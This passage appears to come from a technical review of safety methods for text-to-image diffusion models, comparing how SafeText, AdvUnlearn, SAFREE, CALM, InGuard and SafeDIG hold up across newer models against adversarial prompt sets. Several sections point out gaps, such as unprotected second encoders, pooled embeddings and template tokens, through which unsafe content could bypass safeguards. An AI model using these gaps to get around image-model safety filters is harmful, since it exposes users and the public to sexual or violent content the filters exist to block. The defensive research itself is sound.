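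Hu and colleagues tested SafeText, which moves unsafe embeddings away from their original positions, on five more models. Dreamlike Photoreal, Openjourney and LCM DreamShaper are derived from Stable Diffusion 1, and Juggernaut X is derived from Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). The table gives nudity removal rates, along with LPIPS scores for COCO captions.

| Model | Removal, I2P | Removal, SneakyPrompt | Removal, MMA-Diffusion | LPIPS |
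|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD v1.4 | 0.990 | 0.984 | 0.992 | 0.218 |
| Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 | 0.950 | 0.988 | 0.987 | 0.340 |
| LCM DreamShaper v7 | 0.935 | 0.931 | 0.978 | 0.158 |
| Openjourney v4 | 0.906 | 0.950 | 0.962 | 0.282 |
| Juggernaut X v10 | 0.936 | 0.963 | 0.988 | 0.338 |
| SDXL | 0.902 | 0.933 | 0.911 | 0.293 |

These are good results, although SafeText left between 5% and 10% of the nudity on I2P in the other models, compared with 1% in SD v1.4. But Hu and colleagues don't say whether they reused one tuned encoder or tuned each model's own. SDXL and Juggernaut X each have a second text encoder, which reusing SD v1.4's encoder would leave unprotected. The table therefore supports applying SafeText's training to other models more than it supports moving a trained encoder between them.

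### Why a shared encoder is not enough

Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker results on DreamShaper and Protogen to their dissimilarity from SD v1.4, without testing what kind of dissimilarity matters. One possible cause is that AdvUnlearn's loss depends on SD v1.4's denoiser. Fine-tuning changes a key or value matrix W by some amount ΔW, so the new denoiser computes

(W + ΔW) · c̃ = W · c̃ + ΔW · c̃

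where c̃ is a vector from the safe encoder. Training took only the first term into account. If c̃ still contains traces of unsafe meaning that W barely picks up, ΔW can amplify them.

The new denoiser may also produce unsafe images with less prompting. AdvUnlearn steers an unsafe prompt towards what SD v1.4 would draw without a prompt. A model fine-tuned on glamorous portraits could draw a partly undressed figure from the same embedding, even if the embedding has no unsafe meaning left.

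A third possibility is that the makers of these models fine-tuned the text encoder together with the denoiser. Swapping in AdvUnlearn's encoder would then also discard their changes, which might help explain the larger increases in FID.

Retraining AdvUnlearn with DreamShaper's denoiser would help separate these explanations. If the attack success rate fell to around 20%, the main problem would be that the original encoder was trained to suit a different denoiser. Moving SafeText's encoder from SD v1.4 to DreamShaper would be another useful test, because SafeText trains its encoder without a denoiser.

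### What newer models do with text

SDXL has two text encoders. For each token, it joins 768 numbers from CLIP ViT-L/14, the encoder in SD v1.4, to 1,280 numbers from a larger OpenCLIP encoder. Replacing only CLIP ViT-L/14 with a safe version therefore leaves more than half of each token's numbers unchanged. Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 add a third encoder, T5, a language model trained only on text.

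These models also pass the pooled embedding to the denoiser through a separate path. The embedding enters with the current step number and adjusts features throughout the network. If a sanitiser cleans only the token vectors, unsafe content can still reach the denoiser through the pooled embedding.

In FLUX.1, T5 supplies all the token vectors, and CLIP ViT-L/14 supplies only the pooled embedding. Safe-CLIP's losses appear to act on the pooled embedding, so its encoder would at least produce a vector that FLUX.1's denoiser uses. But if a prompt mentioned a handgun, T5's token vectors would still pass that information to the denoiser.

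The denoisers have changed too. In SD v1.4, every cross-attention layer receives the same prompt embedding c. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 use diffusion transformers, in which the text and the picture pass through the blocks together:

(zᵢ₊₁, cᵢ₊₁) = Bᵢ(zᵢ, cᵢ)

Here Bᵢ is block i, zᵢ represents the picture's features, and cᵢ represents the text vectors. Each block rewrites the text vectors using information from the picture, so a sanitiser controls only the first version, c₁. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* that harmful meaning may be weak in the text at first and become tied to the picture in later blocks.

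More recent models have dropped CLIP altogether. According to *InGuard*, a September 2026 study from Alibaba, Qwen-Image-2512 uses the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B as its text encoder. HunyuanImage-2.1 pairs the same model with ByT5, which reads text byte by byte. Z-Image-Turbo and FLUX.2-klein use versions of Qwen3, and InternVL-U uses InternVL3.5. An encoder tuned for SD v1.4 can't replace any of these encoders, because the models' denoisers take different vectors as input.

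### Recalculating the correction for each model

SAFREE and CALM avoid part of this problem because they derive their unsafe directions from lists of words. To move them to another model, an operator runs the words through that model's encoder. Park and colleagues did this for four newer models and tested them with Ring-A-Bell prompts, in a study they call preliminary. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, with CLIPScores in brackets.

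| Model | Unprotected | SLD | SAFREE | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 69.6 (0.282) | 70.9 (0.276) | 30.4 (0.273) | 24.1 (0.275) |
| FLUX.1 | 73.4 (0.311) | 64.6 (0.269) | 72.2 (0.261) | 43.0 (0.286) |
| SANA1.5 | 39.2 (0.324) | 38.0 (0.275) | 27.8 (0.278) | 16.5 (0.296) |
| OmniGen2 | 62.0 (0.268) | 55.7 (0.268) | 32.9 (0.194) | 19.0 (0.264) |

CALM was the safest on all four models, but it blocked only 41% to 69% of the attacks that succeeded without protection, compared with 90% on SD v1.4. Part of its effect comes from a correction during denoising, and Park and colleagues didn't test the text correction separately on these models.

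SAFREE did almost nothing to stop FLUX.1 from generating nudity. If the test set had 79 prompts, as the percentages suggest, SAFREE stopped one attack out of 58. The correction did reach the denoiser, because the CLIPScore fell from 0.311 to 0.261, which means the images matched their prompts less well.

Xue and colleagues also found that SAFREE failed on FLUX.1. With SAFREE, the share of unsafe images from I2P prompts rose from 24.7% to 30.1%. The researchers had left sexual terms out of its word list to test it on a new category, but the share rose in all seven categories, including the six on the list. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the same version of SAFREE lowered the share from 45.7% to 36.8%.

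Diffusion transformers in general are unlikely to be the reason SAFREE did worse on FLUX.1, since it helped with Stable Diffusion 3.5. The separate path for the pooled embedding doesn't fully explain the result, because SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 have one too. Unlike those models, FLUX.1 takes all its token vectors from T5, so SAFREE may work poorly in T5's embedding space. Park and colleagues found the same trade-off between coverage and selectivity in T5 as in CLIP, so the trade-off doesn't explain why SAFREE did so much worse with T5. Cleaning T5's vectors and CLIP's pooled embedding separately would help locate the problem.

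SafeGuider may be easier to adapt to models with several encoders because it deletes words from the prompt before encoding, so every encoder receives the shortened text. Qi and colleagues report that it is also effective with Flux.

### InGuard: using each model's own embeddings

*InGuard* adds three safeguards to a model without changing its weights. A small classifier averages the token vectors from the model's own text encoder and grades the prompt for pornography, gore and five protected cartoon characters. It blocks the worst prompts, sends moderately risky ones to an embedding correction and lets the rest through unchanged. About halfway through denoising, a detector checks an estimate of the finished picture and stops generation if it looks unsafe.

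Using the model's own encoder makes the classifier both small and accurate. The encoder has already processed the prompt, so the classifier itself needs only 6 to 16 million parameters. It graded pornography correctly for 93.0% to 93.8% of prompts, compared with 90.7% for a separate language model with 282 million parameters.

The embedding correction is called SAGE but is unrelated to the encoder-tuning method of that name. It builds on SAFREE and replaces a token's vector p with

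p̃ = (1 − γ) · p + γ · (I − P_C) · P_ctx · p

P_ctx projects the vector onto a space built from versions of the prompt with one token replaced, and I − P_C removes the part of the vector in the toxic subspace. The weight γ runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the token's suspicion score, whereas SAFREE either corrects a token fully or leaves it unchanged. *InGuard* also reverses the order of SAFREE's two projections. It removes the toxic part last, so at γ = 1 none of the vector remains in the toxic subspace.

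The word list contains English and Chinese terms because these encoders handle both languages. The table shows how often each correction made an unsafe image safe, and how often it noticeably changed a harmless one. Both rates cover only prompts that the classifier had sent for correction.

| Model | Made safe, SAFREE | Made safe, *InGuard* | Harmless images changed, SAFREE | Harmless images changed, *InGuard* |
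|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 49.2% | 67.0% | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 46.7% | 55.9% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 21.4% | 29.9% | 8.6% | 7.5% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 58.2% | 67.6% | 10.0% | 4.9% |
| InternVL-U | 29.2% | 54.1% | 2.6% | 1.2% |

Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage share their main text encoder, but the new correction succeeded almost twice as often on Qwen-Image. As with DreamShaper, sharing an encoder didn't lead to equal protection. HunyuanImage's additional ByT5 encoder may be part of the reason, and the correction also used different settings on the two models.

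Another weakness may come from the template, the standard text that language models place around a user's prompt, because *InGuard* leaves its tokens unchanged. The Qwen encoders process text from left to right, so any template tokens after the prompt can carry its meaning, as CLIP's end markers do. If the denoiser receives those tokens, some unsafe meaning could bypass the correction. The study doesn't measure how much this matters.

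With all three safeguards in place, 97.9% to 98.8% of requests were blocked or produced safe images, up from 44% to 57% without protection. Blocking must account for much of this result, since the correction alone made only 30% to 68% of unsafe images safe. A conventional pair of prompt and image filters was about as safe (97.0% to 98.8%) but blocked 9% to 11% of harmless requests, while *InGuard* blocked or noticeably changed 3% to 5% of them. The training and test prompts came from the same process, so both systems might do worse with prompts from real users.

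The design works on five quite different models, but moving it to another requires a new classifier, correction settings and image detector for that model. The detector was trained on up to 50,000 partly generated images per model. At the reported speeds, generating that many images one at a time on a single graphics card would take about three days for Z-Image-Turbo and 16 days for HunyuanImage.

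*InGuard*'s tests also suggest that a safeguard could look effective on a newer model while doing very little, if it is tested with prompts made for older models. MMA-Diffusion prompts, which attackers optimised against older versions of Stable Diffusion, usually succeed against unprotected SD v1.4 but produced pornographic images in only 1% to 26% of cases on these five models. *InGuard*'s own prompts, which a vision-language model wrote from real photographs, succeeded in 31% to 77% of cases.

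### SafeDIG: steering inside the transformer

Xue and colleagues' method, SafeDIG, can act after the text has begun to mix with the picture. They collect a model's internal activations for pairs of safe and harmful prompts and subtract the harmful activation from the safe one. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds its input from a small number of active features, then learns to reproduce these differences a:

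L = ‖a − D(E(a))‖² + λ · ‖E(a)‖₁

The encoder E turns the difference into features, the decoder D rebuilds the difference from them, and the second term keeps most features at zero. To cover a new kind of harm, Xue and colleagues freeze E and retrain only D on at most a few hundred examples. During generation, SafeDIG either blends the current activation with the autoencoder's output or pushes the activation away from features linked to harm. A scoring rule determines, before training, where to intervene and which of the two operations to use.

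The autoencoder trains on differences between two prompts, but during generation it receives an ordinary activation, because a user's prompt has no safe counterpart. Some of the safety gain may simply come from losing details that the autoencoder can't reproduce.

Xue and colleagues trained SafeDIG on six I2P categories and adapted it to the seventh, sexual content. The share of unsafe images across all seven fell from 24.7% to 11.5% on FLUX.1 Dev and from 45.7% to 25.7% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. ESD, a weight edit designed for U-Nets, lowered FLUX.1's share only to 23.1%, so weight edits, like text-side methods, can transfer poorly. Even with SafeDIG, 38% of prompts on FLUX.1 and 55% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced at least one unsafe image in ten attempts. The FLUX.1 tests used 256-by-256-pixel images, far smaller than the model normally makes, which could affect both the images and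 the detectors.

A further experiment compared steering at different places in FLUX.1. The double-stream blocks process text and picture with separate weights but let them exchange information. The later single-stream blocks use the same weights for both. FID measures how much the steering disturbed the images.

| Where the steering acts | Unsafe images, sexual prompts | Unsafe images, all prompts | FID |
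|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 16.49% | 24.74% | – |
| Text encoder | 12.94% | 20.51% | 1.44 |
| Double-stream block | 11.79% | 18.93% | 6.36 |
| Single-stream block | 14.69% | 24.40% | 11.89 |

Xue and colleagues conclude that the double-stream blocks are the best place to steer. Steering there was the safest option in this test, but it beat steering at the text encoder by less than two percentage points and disturbed the images much more. The experiment didn't adjust the strengths so that each intervention caused the same disturbance. Stronger steering at the text encoder might have closed the gap, so these results don't rule out acting on the text, even in a diffusion transformer.
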